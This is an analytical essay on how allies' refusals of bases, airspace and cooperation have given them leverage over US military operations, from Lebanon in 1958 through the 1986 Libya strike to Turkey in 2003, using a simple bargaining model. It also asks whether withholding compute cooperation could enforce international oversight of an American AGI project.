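# Allied refusals of bases, airspace and cooperation as leverage over the United States, and whether they could enforce oversight of AGI

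## What a refusal of access is and when it gives leverage

The United States fights most of its wars from other countries' territory. Its aircraft fly from allied airfields and cross allied airspace, and its ships take on fuel and ammunition in allied ports. A host state is a country that lets another country's forces or data centres use its territory, ports or airspace. It can refuse that use entirely or only for some purposes, and allies have often done so. In 1986, France and Spain closed their airspace to American bombers flying from Britain to Libya, and the bombers had to fly around. A vote in Turkey's parliament in 2003 kept an American army from invading Iraq from the north. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026, Spain barred American forces from using two bases in Spain for the campaign.

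Allies could in principle also refuse to cooperate on artificial intelligence. American developers need compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models, and allied countries supply some of the machines and chips and host some of the data centres. Several developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. An ally uneasy about such a project might want oversight, meaning a standing right for outsiders to see what the project does and to raise objections that have an effect. Whether withholding help could secure that right depends on how refusals work, and most of the evidence on that comes from military cases.

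### Range, fuel and supply

The political scientist Rachel Metz (2026), in her *Foreign Affairs* essay *Iran and the Hidden Cost of Wartime Access*, gives two reasons why distance ought to defeat even a large army. Most weapons have a short reach. A tank gun cannot fire across an ocean, and a fighter jet soon needs fuel and its pilot needs rest. Armies also use large amounts of fuel, ammunition, spare parts, food and water, and the farther the front is from the depot, the more ships, aircraft and crews they need to deliver these supplies. The United States addresses both problems with wartime access, which is a host state's permission to fight, or support fighting, from or across its territory.

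The war on Iran, more than 6,000 miles from American borders, depended on such permissions. In February 2026 the US Air Force moved hundreds of aircraft from bases in the United States and Europe to Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. Tankers and cargo planes supporting them landed at bases along the way. The aircraft then spread across the region, and F-22 and F-35 fighters flew from Al Udeid in Qatar and Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates.

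Aircraft carriers only partly free the United States from needing foreign bases, according to *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the US Air Force. A carrier can serve as an airfield in international waters without any country's consent, but the patrol planes that protect it from submarines fly from land. Warships that have fired their vertical-launch missiles also have to return to a calm port to reload, and a destroyer has only 96 launch cells, while a typical attack submarine carries around a dozen of these missiles. During the Iran war, a fire disabled the carrier *Gerald Ford*, which ended up at an American naval installation on Crete for repairs.

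Overflight, the passage of military aircraft through another state's airspace, can matter as much as a runway, because even a force with enough bases has to move between them. *Above or Beyond* (Jenkins 2022), an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, gives the example of Oman, which American aircraft crossed more than 5,000 times a year. If Oman closed its airspace, aircraft flying east from the Gulf bases would have to pass close to Iran or take a very long detour. Without Indonesia's permission, bombers flying north from Australia would face a detour of about a thousand nautical miles over Papua New Guinea, which would also have to give permission.

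### Where the right to refuse comes from

Under Article 1 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Civil aircraft on non-scheduled flights may, within limits, cross another member's territory without prior permission. State aircraft, which include military, customs and police planes, need authorisation under Article 3 to fly over or land in another state. They must also follow the terms of that authorisation, so permission for a cargo flight does not cover a bomber.

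The treaty has no exception for wartime, as Jenkins points out, but other rules of international law limit a state's power to refuse overflight. Sovereign airspace ends twelve nautical miles from the coast. Aircraft may pass over international straits, and along the sea lanes that cross island states such as Indonesia and the Philippines, and the United States holds that they may do so in combat formation. Nobody has yet tested the sea-lane rule in a war. Aircraft in distress may also enter sovereign airspace.

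Bases rest on bilateral agreements, which differ in how much control they give the host. According to Ara's *What can the United States do at the Rota base?* (2026), the 1988 agreement between Spain and the United States lets American forces use the Spanish bases for purposes the two countries share, bilaterally or through alliances. Any other use needs Madrid's prior authorisation, and Spain's government held that the attack on Iran did. The British arrangement is shorter and vaguer. In January 1952 President Truman and Prime Minister Churchill reaffirmed that using American bases in Britain in an emergency "would be a matter for joint decision" (Truman Library, 1952). When a member of parliament later asked which non-nuclear uses this covered, the Prime Minister replied that the understanding was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960). Neither text sets out what happens if the two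 governments disagree.

Permission to keep a base is different from permission to fight from it. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh call these peacetime access and contingency access, and either can exist without the other. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, for example, American forces flew from airfields in France and Hungary, where the United States had no bases.

The law of neutrality gives hosts a reason to insist on the distinction. In *The U.S.-Iran War*, an analysis for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Bertina Kudrin (2026) cites Hague Convention V, which forbids a neutral state from letting either side use its territory for military operations. The ban covers certain installations that a warring state set up before the war, so an old base agreement does not excuse new attacks. The Gulf monarchies never signed the convention, but many scholars consider its rules binding on all states as customary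 law.

A refusal does not physically stop an air force. The United States can also get around one by defying it, but this can lead to further refusals later. In 1975 President Ford sent troops from bases in Thailand to recover the *Mayaguez*, a hijacked American merchant ship, after the Thai prime minister had expressly forbidden it. The crew came home, but Thailand then refused to renew American basing rights. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh connect the expulsion directly to anger over the raid. In 2002 Austria cleared a single American tanker to cross its airspace, and two F-117 stealth aircraft flew hidden beneath the tanker's wings until Austrian fighters came up to inspect. Within a year, Jenkins notes, Austria was refusing to let American troops in Germany cross the country by air or rail on their way towards Iraq.

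### Grades of refusal

Outright denial is the extreme case. A host can also give conditional consent, allowing support flights but not combat, defensive missions but not attacks, or the use of its airspace but not its bases.

Saudi Arabia restricted Prince Sultan Air Base to non-lethal operations during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Macedonia prohibited offensive operations from its soil during the Kosovo war, and an American army task force went to Albania instead. In 2026 Britain declined to support the initial attack on Iran, but within days it offered what the Institute for Government, a London think tank, calls "defensive" support for British bases and allies in the region. Spain tightened its restrictions over time. It shut the two jointly run bases early in the war, then closed its airspace to American forces in late March. Switzerland approved some overflight requests and rejected others.

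The grades are harder to tell apart in a war than on paper. When Qatar shoots down an incoming missile, it is defending itself, but it may also be saving American refuelling aircraft parked nearby. Kudrin doubts that anyone can cleanly separate defending the host from helping American forces when the two share radars and command systems. Official statements are also an unreliable guide to what governments do. The United Arab Emirates declared that it would not let its territory be used for any hostile action against Iran, but Metz, going by the movements of American aircraft, places Al Dhafra, an air base in the UAE, among the war's main air hubs. Some public refusals are evidently meant for Tehran or for the public at home, so a count of refusals based on official statements would be too high.

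### What a refusal can achieve

A refusal may stop an operation, or it may let the operation go ahead but make it more expensive, slower and riskier. It may instead give the refusing government influence, if Washington changes the target, timing or purpose, or promises to consult, in exchange for consent.

Simple arithmetic separates these results. Let *B* be what the operation is worth to Washington, and let *w* be the cost of the best workaround, meaning a way to carry on without the refused help. Both are in money, with delay and danger somehow converted. If the host refuses, Washington can go ahead and end up with *B* − *w*, or give up and end up with nothing. It gives up only if *w* exceeds *B*. Now suppose the host offers its consent for a concession that costs Washington *c*. Accepting leaves Washington with *B* − *c*, which beats both alternatives as long as *c* is below both *w*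 and *B*. So the most Washington should concede is the smaller of *w* and *B*.

The host keeps refusing only if what it gains by refusing, *G*, exceeds the retaliation it expects, *R*. *R* is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance that Washington carries it out. The host will consent in exchange for any concession worth more to it than *G* − *R*.

Metz's larger project on wartime access, outlined in CISAC's *Military Access* (2026), the notice of a talk at Stanford, traces most denials to domestic politics: governments refuse when open alignment with Washington would do them too much political damage at home. That damage belongs in *G*, along with the missiles a host hopes to avoid. The political scientist Brian Blankenship argued in a July 2026 roundtable, Blankenship, Preble and colleagues' *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?*, that restrictions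 are less likely where a host sees the American presence as protection against its neighbours. Such a host could lose that protection by refusing, and that loss belongs in *R*. On this view, the bases most at risk of restrictions are in the countries that need the United States least.

An operation might be worth 100 to Washington, in arbitrary units. One host has the only airfields within fighter range, and using carriers and distant bombers instead would add a burden of 130. The host would gain 40 by keeping out of the war. Washington threatens to cut off aid worth 50, and the host puts the chance of that at 40 per cent, so *R* is 20. The host refuses because 40 is more than 20, and the operation stops because 130 is more than 100. A deal is still possible, because the host would accept anything above 20 and Washington should be willing to offer up to 100.

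Then a second host offers its airfields. It wants 15 for its consent, and the longer distance adds 10 in fuel and tankers, so the best workaround now costs 25 instead of 130.

| Situation | *w* | If the first host refuses | Most Washington should concede to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other host | 130 | The operation stops | 100 |
| Second host asks 15 | 25 | It goes ahead, 25 dearer | 25 |
| Second host asks 5 | 15 | It goes ahead, 15 dearer | 15 |
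| Both hosts refuse | 130 | The operation stops | 100 |

Without changing its own position, the first host has lost the power to stop the operation and three quarters of what it could have asked for. If the second host asks for only 5, Washington should reject the first host's minimum of 20, and the two will not reach a deal. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh recommend that American planners ask several countries for the same access, because doing so "reduces the leverage that any one state has". Spain's position in March 2026 fits the middle rows. Jordi Calvo, a researcher at the Centre Delàs, told Ara that Trump had not forced the issue because he had enough other bases to do without the Spanish ones.

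Hosts can undo this by refusing together, as in the last row. But each host then knows that Washington would pay up to 100 to whichever one breaks ranks, so the temptation to defect is greatest when the joint refusal is working. Washington can also retaliate against one member at a time.

The example also assumes that the first host wanted only to stay out of the war. A host that wanted to prevent the war gains much less from a refusal that the United States can work around, because the host avoids taking part but the war still happens.

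### Cheap access and unwise wars

Metz argues that governments considering war ask whether they can achieve their aims without unacceptable losses or expense. Easy access makes more wars feasible and reduces the losses and expense of each, so Washington uses force even when it is unclear that force will serve its aims. She concludes that permissive hosts make unwise wars more likely, and that the United States might benefit if hosts became stricter after Iran. She grants that access can also deter war, since a state tempted to attack its neighbour may hold back if American forces can get there.

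The mechanism is plausible. In the terms above, a low cost of fighting lets Washington go ahead with operations that have a low *B*. But the essay's evidence for it is weak. Metz lists many wars that access made possible, but the list doesn't show which of them a higher cost of fighting would have prevented. Also, *B* is Washington's own estimate of an operation's value, so a higher cost screens out the wars that Washington itself thinks barely worth fighting. An unwise war is often one whose value a government has badly overrated, and refusals would do least to prevent those wars.

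Christopher Preble of the Stimson Center, who took part in the same roundtable as Blankenship, shares the diagnosis and adds a second mechanism, in which troops stationed within an enemy's reach become a reason to strike that enemy first. But he does not want foreign governments to provide the remedy. He argues in Blankenship and colleagues that the decision should not pass to "a handful of princes and emirs" when Congress could take it back and Washington could bring most of the troops home. His objection would apply equally to allies who claimed a say over an American AI project. Those allies would have to answer that the project's risks extend beyond the United States.

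### From one operation to a standing duty

Allies have used refusals of access against single, visible operations. It is unclear whether refusals could also enforce a duty that continues for years, such as oversight of AGI, and the bargaining test suggests where they would have difficulty.

If Washington came to see AGI as decisive for its security or its economy, *B* would be enormous, and hardly any workaround would cost more than that. Refusal would then be unlikely to stop the project. At most, it could win allies a say in the project, and only if granting that say cost Washington less than *w*. Allies' leverage therefore depends heavily on supply-chain chokepoints, where *w* is high because there are few substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy way round.

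The withheld good must also stay hard to replace. A host bargaining over one air strike needs its runway to be irreplaceable for a week, but allies enforcing oversight need what they withhold to be irreplaceable for as long as the oversight lasts. Washington has a reason to keep its promise only while breaking it would be worse for it than keeping it, and meanwhile it can spend money on becoming less dependent. Jenkins argues that the likelihood of closed airspace should push Air Force designers towards aircraft with longer range. Marcel Sebastián Anduiza Pimentel, another member of the July roundtable, expects contested access to be replaced by smaller, less formal arrangements, which attract less scrutiny in the host country, more often than it is denied.

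A host government also needs to know how its bases are being used. A strike on Libya is hard to miss, but much of what happens at a base is less visible. In March 2026 a flight-tracking website recorded an American C-17 transport landing at Rota, one of the two bases Spain had closed to the war, and leaving for Sicily a few hours later. Spain's defence ministry did not clarify the plane's final destination. Calvo thought that the Americans could choose not to inform Spain, that the Spaniards could choose not to ask, and that Spain had no means of monitoring every movement. If a government cannot always tell what a transport plane on its own runway is for, it will find it even harder to tell what is being trained on a distant computer cluster.

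An ally that fears AGI is also in the position of the host that wanted there to be no war. Keeping its territory out of the project does little for it if the danger arrives anyway, so most of its gain depends on changing what the project does.

The British understanding on joint decision is one standing right in military practice of roughly the kind an overseer would want. It had no expiry date and no list of covered missions. But it applies to what American forces do from bases in Britain, and oversight of an AGI project would have to cover work that Americans do in the United States.

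## Cold War refusals, 1958 to 1986: Lebanon, the airlift to Israel and the strike on Libya

The British understanding on joint decision applied in April 1986, when American bombers took off from England to attack Libya and neither France nor Spain would let them use its airspace. By then, allies had been refusing such requests for almost thirty years. Usually, Washington wanted to respond to a crisis in the Middle East or Africa with forces it kept in Europe to face the Soviet Union.

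### Lebanon, the Congo and the war of 1967

On 14 July 1958 Arab nationalists overthrew Iraq's pro-Western monarchy. Lebanon's president, Camille Chamoun, asked Washington for troops the same day, and US Marines began landing near Beirut the next day. Two airborne battle groups then flew in from France and Germany. Many American aircraft had short ranges at the time, so they needed landing and overflight rights along the route. By Pettyjohn and Kavanagh's count, Greece, Austria and Israel changed their permissions a total of ten times in a little over three and a half months.

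Greece feared attacks on its citizens in Egypt. On 17 July it limited American landings at Athens to westbound flights with 48 hours' notice, and a few hours later it banned all but emergency landings. It also stopped the US Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft from operating, so the Navy moved them elsewhere. Three days later Greece partly relented. Austria cited the permanent neutrality it had declared in 1955, and Switzerland refused overflight throughout.

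Meanwhile British troops had flown to Jordan to protect King Hussein and were running short of fuel. Saudi Arabia had encouraged the intervention but would not let American aircraft carry fuel across its territory from Bahrain, because the press had reported its help. The aircraft flew from Beirut over Israel instead. Israel insisted that they stay above 14,500 feet, which ruled out the C-119, the most efficient transport for the route. On 2 August the Soviet Union protested and Israel withdrew its permission. The Eisenhower administration sharply rebuked Prime Minister Ben-Gurion, and on 5 August he let the flights resume.

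The refusals did not keep the Marines out of Lebanon, but Washington had to do some rerouting and use some less suitable aircraft. Secrecy makes the record of who refused less clear. Libya let American aircraft use Wheelus, a large US air base near Tripoli, as long as nobody announced it and the aircraft did not stay overnight. Yet a list that Jenkins quotes includes Libya among the countries that refused.

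The same list includes refusals by Portugal and France, which denied bases and airspace in 1962 over Washington's part in the Congo crisis, and by Spain, which denied its bases in 1967 for the evacuation of American citizens during the Arab-Israeli war. An evacuation is among the most harmless military missions, so Spain presumably objected to being seen to help.

Washington sometimes avoided a refusal by not asking. In 1964 rebels in the Congo were holding more than a thousand hostages, most of them Belgian, and the US Air Force wanted to fly Belgian paratroopers there through Wheelus, its base in Libya. The State Department would not let it ask the Libyan government, which was negotiating over the base's future and was under Egyptian pressure to close it. The aircraft took a longer route through Ascension, a British island in the South Atlantic.

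During the Vietnam War the Air Force wanted a base for its B-52 bombers closer than Guam, and Okinawa was among the best candidates. The United States governed the island and had no formal duty to consult Tokyo about its use. But bombing raids from there in July 1965 caused an uproar in Japan, and American officials then kept the B-52s away except in emergencies. In 1967 Thailand let the bombers use the airfield at U-Tapao, from which missions were about ten hours shorter than from Guam. The reaction in Japan had thus led the United States to accept much longer missions for two years, although Japan had no right to block the raids and had not refused anything.

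### The airlift to Israel

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and within days Israel was running low on ammunition. The US Defense Department had no plan for supplying it. *Airlift Operations Of The Military Airlift Command* (1975), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reports that officials first looked for ways to supply Israel without sending American military aircraft into the war zone. But Israel's airliners could not carry enough, and American commercial airlines declined to fly because they expected Arab retaliation. On 12 October President Nixon ordered a military airlift.

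Western Europe bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the Middle East, and Arab producers were threatening an embargo. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh find that many European governments declared themselves neutral before Washington had asked them for anything. West Germany was at first willing to ignore the United States moving some American arms out of the country. After the press learned that Israeli ships were loading them at Bremerhaven, Bonn publicly demanded that the shipments stop. GAO lists Britain, Spain, Italy, Greece and Turkey as countries whose bases American transport aircraft normally used but could not use for the airlift.

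That left Portugal, which had an air base at Lajes in the Azores, roughly halfway along the route. In the State Department's *Telegram 202479 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Portugal*, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the senior American diplomat in Lisbon to announce ten to twenty flights a day by chartered civilian aircraft, starting that night. Kissinger hoped the Portuguese would simply take note. Instead, their foreign minister, Patricio, asked in return for surface-to-air missiles for Portuguese Guinea, one of Portugal's African colonies, and general political support.

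Nixon answered on 13 October with a personal letter to the prime minister, Marcello Caetano, sent in the State Department's *Telegram 203571*. He refused to bargain and said he could not supply the weapons, but he was willing to consult if terrorism or an oil boycott followed. He wrote that a refusal would "force us to adopt measures which cannot but hurt our relationship", and that if the United States had to find another route, it would remember this when Portugal ran into trouble. The American diplomat was instructed to add that news of Portugal's attitude would destroy whatever support the country still had in Congress.

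Caetano yielded the same day. In his reply, in the State Department's *Telegram 203651*, he complained that he had no time to consult the organs of the state or even his own advisers, and that he was in the middle of an election. He did not want to drive Nixon to "the violent measures which it leaves to assume". He authorised the flights, relying on Nixon's word that Portugal would not be left defenceless. Patricio told the embassy that Caetano had overruled him. The permission covered only American aircraft, so it would not have allowed an earlier plan for Israeli planes to collect the cargo at Lajes.

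Portugal bargained hard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nickel Grass* (1998), a history of the airlift, but there is little sign that it won anything. After Portugal agreed to let the airlift use Lajes, its base in the Azores, its ambassador asked again for missiles. In *Letter From Portuguese Prime Minister Caetano to President Nixon*, which reached the State Department on 2 November, Caetano protested that Congress was voting an arms embargo on Portugal while Washington demanded its cooperation. The airlift did get Portugal some attention, since Kissinger passed on Nixon's order for a priority review of the base talks in *National Security Study Memorandum 189*. The talks had stalled when the base agreement expired in 1974, but Portugal let the Americans keep using Lajes anyway (Unredacted, *Document Friday*, 2010).

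#### What Lajes was worth

The airlift ran from 13 October to 14 November, apart from two late flights. GAO counts 569 flights and 22,497 tons. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 567 flights and 22,395 tons, and the two late flights probably account for the difference. C-141 transports made 422 of the flights. The larger C-5s made the rest and carried nearly half the cargo.

From the Azores the aircraft flew through the Strait of Gibraltar and along the middle of the Mediterranean, staying out of every country's airspace. On 22 October the Air Force moved the route south of Crete at Greece's request. Cargo from West Germany had to travel west to the Azores before heading to Israel.

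GAO also calculated that, without a stop on the way, the C-141 could not have reached Israel and the C-5 could have carried only 33 tons there, instead of the 73 it averaged. Moving all the airlift's cargo that way would have taken about 680 C-5 flights in 33 days, or about 21 a day. During the actual airlift, the US government never let more than six C-5s a day land in Israel, and on an average day 46 of the Air Force's 77 C-5s were out of action for repairs or lack of parts.

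So the workaround, *w* in the bargaining test, would have been ruinous for the United States, and Caetano controlled the one runway that mattered. He could have demanded a great deal for its use, but he settled for a promise to consult because refusing would have hurt Portugal more than it helped. Portugal had less to gain by refusing than its neighbours did, since it was less exposed to an embargo: it could import nearly 150,000 barrels of oil a day from Angola, its colony. It was also fighting to keep its colonies with few friends abroad, and Nixon was threatening to withdraw the support of the most important one, the United States.

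The airlift's effect on the war is less clear than its reputation suggests. Only 39 per cent of its tonnage, about 8,800 tons, had arrived by the cease-fire agreement of 24 October, and ships eventually delivered most of what the United States sent. GAO judged that too few tanks and other oversized items arrived to affect the outcome. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the airlift a key to the victory, mainly because Israel no longer had to hoard ammunition and could go on the offensive. Both judgements can be right. The first C-5 to land brought 97 tons of howitzer shells when Israeli forces were down to their last supplies, and a few such loads could have mattered more than all the tanks that came later.

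#### Needing fewer stopovers

The Air Force concluded from the airlift that it should refuel its transports in flight. According to GAO, C-5s refuelled this way could have carried full loads directly from the United States to Israel. Rothwell (1978), in *Followup Survey of Improvements Made in Military Airlift Command Operations*, explained that the obstacle in 1973 was a shortage of trained crews. By January 1978 about 80 per cent of C-5 crews had qualified. The C-141 also needed new equipment, and the modification to add it was still only a proposal.

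In a little over four years, and largely through a training programme, the United States had removed much of the value of the runway access Portugal could bargain with. Its dependence on foreign runways did not quite disappear, because tankers need runways too.

Washington was furious with the refusers. The National Security Archive describes Kissinger's rage at West European governments that he saw as acting like "jackals" and "hostile powers". Washington and London also fell out over intelligence that year. But the refusers got at least part of what they wanted. Arab producers extended their embargo to Portugal but not to Britain or France, although everyone paid higher oil prices.

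### The strike on Libya

On 5 April 1986 a bomb in a Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers killed two of them. The American and West German governments announced that they had evidence of Libyan responsibility, and President Reagan decided to strike back. Planners at Lakenheath, an airfield in eastern England where the US Air Force kept F-111 bombers, already had more than thirty plans for such a raid. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Dorado Canyon* (1999), named after the operation, most were variations on a plan for about six F-111s to cross France and reach Libya by surprise.

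France refused overflight. Spain reportedly refused twice, first to let the bombers cross its territory and then to let American tankers stationed in Spain refuel them on the way. Accounts differ on which other allies refused. Air & Space Forces Magazine and the list in Jenkins add West Germany and Italy, but Pettyjohn and Kavanagh state that Washington never asked Italy for support.

The Europeans mostly feared what Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, would do after a strike. A limited one would hurt him but leave him in power, and they lived much closer to him than the Americans did. France had citizens held hostage in Lebanon and said afterwards that it had not wanted to escalate "the chain of violence". Italy's prime minister, Bettino Craxi, warned that an attack would set off more extremism. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a less charitable explanation, that the Europeans lost their nerve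 and feared for their business.

#### Britain's consent

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, agreed to let the bombers fly from bases in Britain. Reagan had to ask her because of the understanding that the use of those bases was a joint decision. In the House of Commons the day after the raid, Thatcher referred to consultation arrangements that successive governments had kept for more than thirty years.

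Thatcher justified her consent legally as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Politically, she argued that American forces were in Europe to defend it, that terrorists had attacked them there, and that Britain could hardly stop the Americans from defending their own people. She consented only to action against specific Libyan targets with a demonstrable part in terrorism, and reserved Britain's position on anything broader.

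This was conditional consent under a standing right, and Washington did ask before it acted. It is harder to tell whether the condition changed anything. One of the five targets was the Azziziyah Barracks in Tripoli, which housed the command centre of Libyan intelligence and one of Qaddafi's residences. The bombs damaged the residence. A limit on the purpose of a strike leaves much to whoever chooses the aiming points, because a target with two uses can meet the limit on paper while serving another purpose.

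The understanding did not commit Britain to saying yes, either. In 1973 British bases had been closed to the airlift under the same arrangement.

#### The cost of the detour

The bombers flew out over the Atlantic, around France and Spain, through the Strait of Gibraltar and east along the Mediterranean. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh put the outward journey at about 2,800 nautical miles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the round trip took 13 hours and each aircraft refuelled eight to twelve times. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *1986 - Operation El Dorado Canyon* gives a slightly greater distance, 3,500 miles, and four refuellings each way.

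The shortest route from Lakenheath to Tripoli is about 1,300 nautical miles, and a route over eastern France and Corsica is barely longer. If Spain had opened its airspace but France had not, the bombers could have flown around Brittany and across Spain to the Mediterranean, a distance of about 1,800 nautical miles. The table scales flying time and refuellings in proportion to distance. Its first two rows give the shortest paths, so a real mission would have flown somewhat farther.

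| Route | One way, nautical miles | Round trip, hours | Refuellings per bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over France (estimate) | 1,300 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Over Spain only (estimate) | 1,800 | 8 | 5 to 8 |
| Around both (flown) | 2,800 | 13 | 8 to 12 |

The French and Spanish refusals together roughly doubled the length of the mission. France's mattered more, because the bombers would not have needed Spanish airspace if France had opened its own. Either country could have shortened the trip by consenting, so the effect of each refusal depended partly on the other.

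The Air Force used 29 tankers to cover the extra distance, some of them called in from Louisiana, California and North Carolina. According to an account quoted by Defense Media Network, orders from Washington kept the raid at 18 bombers even after France refused, which sharply increased the number of tankers needed.

#### How the raid went

Twenty-four F-111s took off on 14 April, along with five EF-111s to jam Libyan radar. Six of the bombers and one of the jammers turned back after the first refuelling, as planned. The remaining 18 F-111s attacked Tripoli while aircraft from two carriers attacked Benghazi.

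Only four of the 18 bombers hit their targets. Seven missed, six broke off because of technical faults or the rules of engagement, and one crashed, killing both crew members, almost certainly after a missile hit it. At the Azziziyah Barracks, only two of nine bombers released their bombs. The combined raid killed 37 people in Libya, and one bomb landed near the French embassy.

The detour must have contributed to this record, though it may not fully explain it. A normal F-111 sortie in Europe lasted about two hours, but these crews had been flying for more than six when they reached Tripoli. Most of them had never seen combat, and none had refuelled at night in radio silence from the KC-10, the larger of the two tanker types. Long flights also strained the aircraft's electronics.

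But the F-111F already had reliability problems, according to The Mobility Forum's *Mobility Operations* (2020), and the rules of engagement required a crew to abort if any critical system failed, even in the last seconds of a bombing run. The size of the raid also made it less effective. Colonel Sam Westbrook, who commanded the bombers' wing, had thought 18 aircraft too many because leaks to the press had put the Libyans on alert and a long line of bombers would give their gunners time to concentrate on the later ones. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and several senior generals wanted the larger force and prevailed.

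At most, access to French airspace would have prevented all six aborts. If those crews had then done as well as the 12 who pressed on, of whom four succeeded, they would have added roughly two successful attacks. Fatigue may also explain some of the seven misses, but there is no good way to estimate how many. The missile probably had nothing to do with the route. On this evidence, the detour made a mediocre result worse, but the main causes were the aircraft, the rules and the plan.

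Air & Space Forces Magazine still counts the raid a success because Libyan-sponsored attacks on Americans fell sharply in the following months. If that is right, the raid achieved what Washington wanted even though the operation was badly degraded.

#### What refusing cost France and Spain, and what it bought

American resentment lasted, and thirteen years after the strike Air & Space Forces Magazine was still writing of the allies' "faintheartedness". But France and Spain seem to have suffered little beyond that resentment. The United States had no bases in France to withdraw. It had several in Spain that it wanted to keep, and in 1988 it signed the agreement that still gives Spain a say over their use. Spain had also given some help on the night of the strike, when it allowed an F-111 that had overheated on the way home to land at Rota.

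The governments that refused to help with the raid had wanted to avoid Qaddafi's revenge. Libya fired two missiles at an American coast guard station on the Italian island of Lampedusa, and both missed. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh also list attempts to kill American diplomats in Sudan and South Yemen, the murder of three American and British hostages in Lebanon, and foiled plots against an airport in Britain and an American officers' club in Turkey. France and Spain are not on the list, but that is weak evidence that refusal protected them. Italy did nothing for the raid either, and Libya fired on it anyway because it was close and had Americans on its soil.

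The refusals did not ease the larger European worry that an attack would start a cycle of reprisals, because the attack went ahead anyway. By staying out of it, France and Spain also gave up any chance to shape it, whereas Thatcher was able to attach a condition to her cooperation.

### Why one willing host was enough

The 1973 airlift to Israel and the 1986 strike on Libya each went ahead because one European government agreed to help, but Portugal's agreement in 1973 mattered far more than Britain's in 1986. If Portugal had also refused, closing Lajes to American aircraft, the airlift would have shrunk to a small fraction of its size.

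In 1986 even a British refusal might not have stopped the raid. John Lehman, Navy secretary at the time, claimed in his 1988 memoir that the two carriers off Libya could have carried out the whole raid. Air Force officials involved in the planning replied that the carriers had too few aircraft to hit all five targets at once, and that waiting for one or two more carriers would have delayed the raid and lost whatever surprise was left. Even if the Air Force was right, Washington could still have launched a smaller or later raid after a united European refusal. Britain's power to extract terms therefore depended on how much Reagan valued hitting Tripoli and Benghazi on the same night.

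Britain and Portugal also consented for different reasons. Thatcher thought the raid was justified and was willing to defend it in Parliament. Caetano's government considered the airlift the largest risk in its history but gave way to a US threat. A joint refusal can therefore fail if one member agrees with Washington or if one cannot withstand its pressure. In 1973 Nixon needed a runway from only one European ally, and Portugal was the most isolated and the least afraid of the oil embargo.

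## From the Gulf refusals of the 1990s to Turkey's vote in 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft based in Turkey and Saudi Arabia patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. Both hosts tolerated the patrols for years but were much less willing to let the same aircraft bomb Iraq whenever the United States wanted to punish its ruler, Saddam Hussein.

### Refusals over Iraq in 1996 and 1998

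On 31 August 1996 Iraqi troops, allied with one Kurdish faction, occupied the Kurdish town of Irbil in an area under UN protection. The United States planned to respond with aircraft based in the region. According to *The Access Issue* (1998), an article in the Air & Space Forces Association's magazine, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Jordan all refused to let strikes start from their territory, since they tended to see the fighting as Iraq's internal affair. Distance and the danger to aircraft ruled out strikes from carriers. The United States instead fired cruise missiles from B-52 bombers, ships and submarines at southern Iraq, although Irbil is in the north. Caspar Weinberger, the former defense secretary, thought Turkey and Saudi Arabia had refused because they had no idea what Washington was trying to achieve.

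In early 1998 the Clinton administration prepared to bomb Iraq for shutting UN weapons inspectors out of Saddam's palaces. Saudi Arabia would not let American fighters based there take part. Saudi officials said privately that they would support an attack that did Saddam real harm, but they expected a limited one to leave him in power and vengeful. European governments had feared the same of Qaddafi in 1986. But the Saudis were asking for a bigger attack, so they would consent only if the United States used a minimum level of force.

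The United States had about a hundred aircraft in Saudi Arabia. To make up for them, it sent B-52s to Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and a second carrier to the Gulf. Kuwait agreed to strikes from its bases. Washington settled for Saddam's promise to readmit the inspectors, which he broke in August.

The article concluded that refusals had never stopped a significant operation to which the United States was "seriously committed". It also cited a consultancy's finding that access problems had affected fewer than 1 per cent of Air Force deployments between 1990 and 1997. The Air Force had commissioned that study, and the article was part of its quarrel with the Navy, which was using the refusals to argue for more carriers. Most deployments are routine movements that no host would object to, so the percentage is weak evidence of how hosts respond to planned attacks.

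The words "seriously committed" make the conclusion hard to test, because whenever Washington drops an operation after a refusal, one can say it was never serious. The 1998 crisis fits the conclusion poorly. By the article's own account, the United States could not carry out a sustained, effective attack without the aircraft in Saudi Arabia, and the attack did not happen. But Saddam's promise also gave Washington a reason to stand down, so the Saudi refusal may have been only part of the cause.

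General Michael Dugan, a former Air Force chief of staff, told the magazine that access is "not an on/off switch" but affects how quickly, safely and heavily a force can strike. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre in Virginia, supports him. It found that without bases in the region, long-range bombers could still hit fixed targets within a day, but land-based aircraft could not strike targets that had to be hit soon after they were found.

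### What Washington asked of Turkey

In January 1991, Turkey's parliament voted to let American aircraft attack Iraq from Turkish bases, and President Turgut Özal had little trouble finding the votes. The United States had not asked to put an army in Turkey then, but it did in 2002, because its planners wanted a heavy armoured force to enter Iraq from the north while the main invasion came from Kuwait.

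The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a May 2003 report for Congress, describes the negotiations. Washington reportedly began by asking to bring in more than 80,000 troops, and Turkey offered to take 15,000. They settled on 62,000 troops, 255 warplanes and 65 helicopters for six months. The largest American force in Turkey during the Cold War had numbered 25,000. The Americans also wanted to use nine airfields and the Mediterranean ports of Mersin and Iskenderun.

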